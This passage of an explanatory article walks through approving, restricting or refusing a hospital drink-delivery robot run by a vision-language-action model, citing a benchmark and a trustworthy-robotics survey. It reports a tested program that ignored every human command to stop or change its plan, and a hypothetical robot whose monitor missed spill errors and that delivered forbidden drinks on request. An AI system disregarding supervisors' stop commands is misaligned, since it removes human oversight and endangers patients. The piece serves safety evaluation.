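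The program that scored 0.72 detected none of the commands in which a human supervisor told it to stop or change its plan. Good results elsewhere offset this failure in the average, which would be unacceptable on a ward. Qin and colleagues also publish the separate scores, and a hospital should set a minimum for each. They have not tested the benchmark on real robots, and it doesn't measure how often a robot injures people or examine a model's internal workings. Their programs choose between named actions, such as opening a cabinet, so the results reveal little about how a VLA would move a cup.

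*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole life of a robot, from research and design to decommissioning, and describes how an error at one stage changes the inputs to the next. In the hospital's case, recordings that showed only people sitting up could affect the VLA's training, the inspection and the monitor's threshold. A reviewer who examined each of these separately might miss that the same recordings had affected all three.

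Yang and colleagues organise their principles under five headings: robust and safe operation, human-centred values, integrity with privacy and equity, accountability and oversight, and sustainability. Their work is a survey and theoretical framework, not a procedure tested on robots. A reviewer can use the headings to spot a neglected subject, such as who can audit the robot's hardware, but not to decide how many spills are acceptable.

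### Approve, restrict or refuse

Suppose the hospital's reviewer has these results. The force limiter and the barcode check passed all their tests. About one delivery in 100 goes to a patient lying flat. In 300 trials with volunteers in this position, the VLA made six errors that would have spilled the drink, and the monitor missed all six. In 200 trials where the patient's record forbade drinks before surgery, the robot brought the tea four times after someone told it to.

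The reviewer can't approve the robot for all patients. Errors with patients lying flat make up about a fifth of all spill errors, so the expected harm is 2.8 in 100,000. The four forbidden drinks are also unacceptable, because one could delay an operation or endanger the patient.

Refusing the robot altogether would be right if the dangerous deliveries looked like all the others, or if the hospital had no reliable way to prevent them. Here the trials have identified two specific problems, and the hospital can deal with both by restricting the robot's operating conditions:

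- Nurses bring hot drinks to patients who are lying flat.
- The robot delivers only what the hospital's ordering system has released, after checking the patient's current record. It declines spoken requests for food and drink.
- The gripper gets a force sensor that detects a pull on the cup.
- The robot starts on one ward, with drinks below 50°C, and the hospital counts every spill as if the drink had been hot.

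Excluding patients who are lying flat removes the errors that the monitor couldn't detect. If the other failures are independent, harm falls to 0.8 in 100,000 even without the force sensor. But if one in ten of the excluded deliveries takes place anyway, harm rises to 1.0 in 100,000, which leaves no margin. The VLA shouldn't decide who is lying flat, because it might misjudge the patients it handles badly. Nurses can mark these patients in the ordering system, and the hospital can check how often they forget.

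With the force sensor, the estimate is about 0.2 in 100,000, including those mistakes. It still holds only if the sensor, the monitor and the limits fail for different reasons, so the maker has to test them together by deliberately provoking errors before the hospital serves hot drinks.

The reviewer therefore approves the robot with these restrictions, for one version of the model and one ward. The hospital can add patients lying flat once the maker has changed the robot and shown in new trials that it meets the spill limit for these patients. A second spill within 10,000 deliveries reopens the decision, and a single forbidden meal or drink stops all food and drink deliveries until the hospital knows how the item got past the check.
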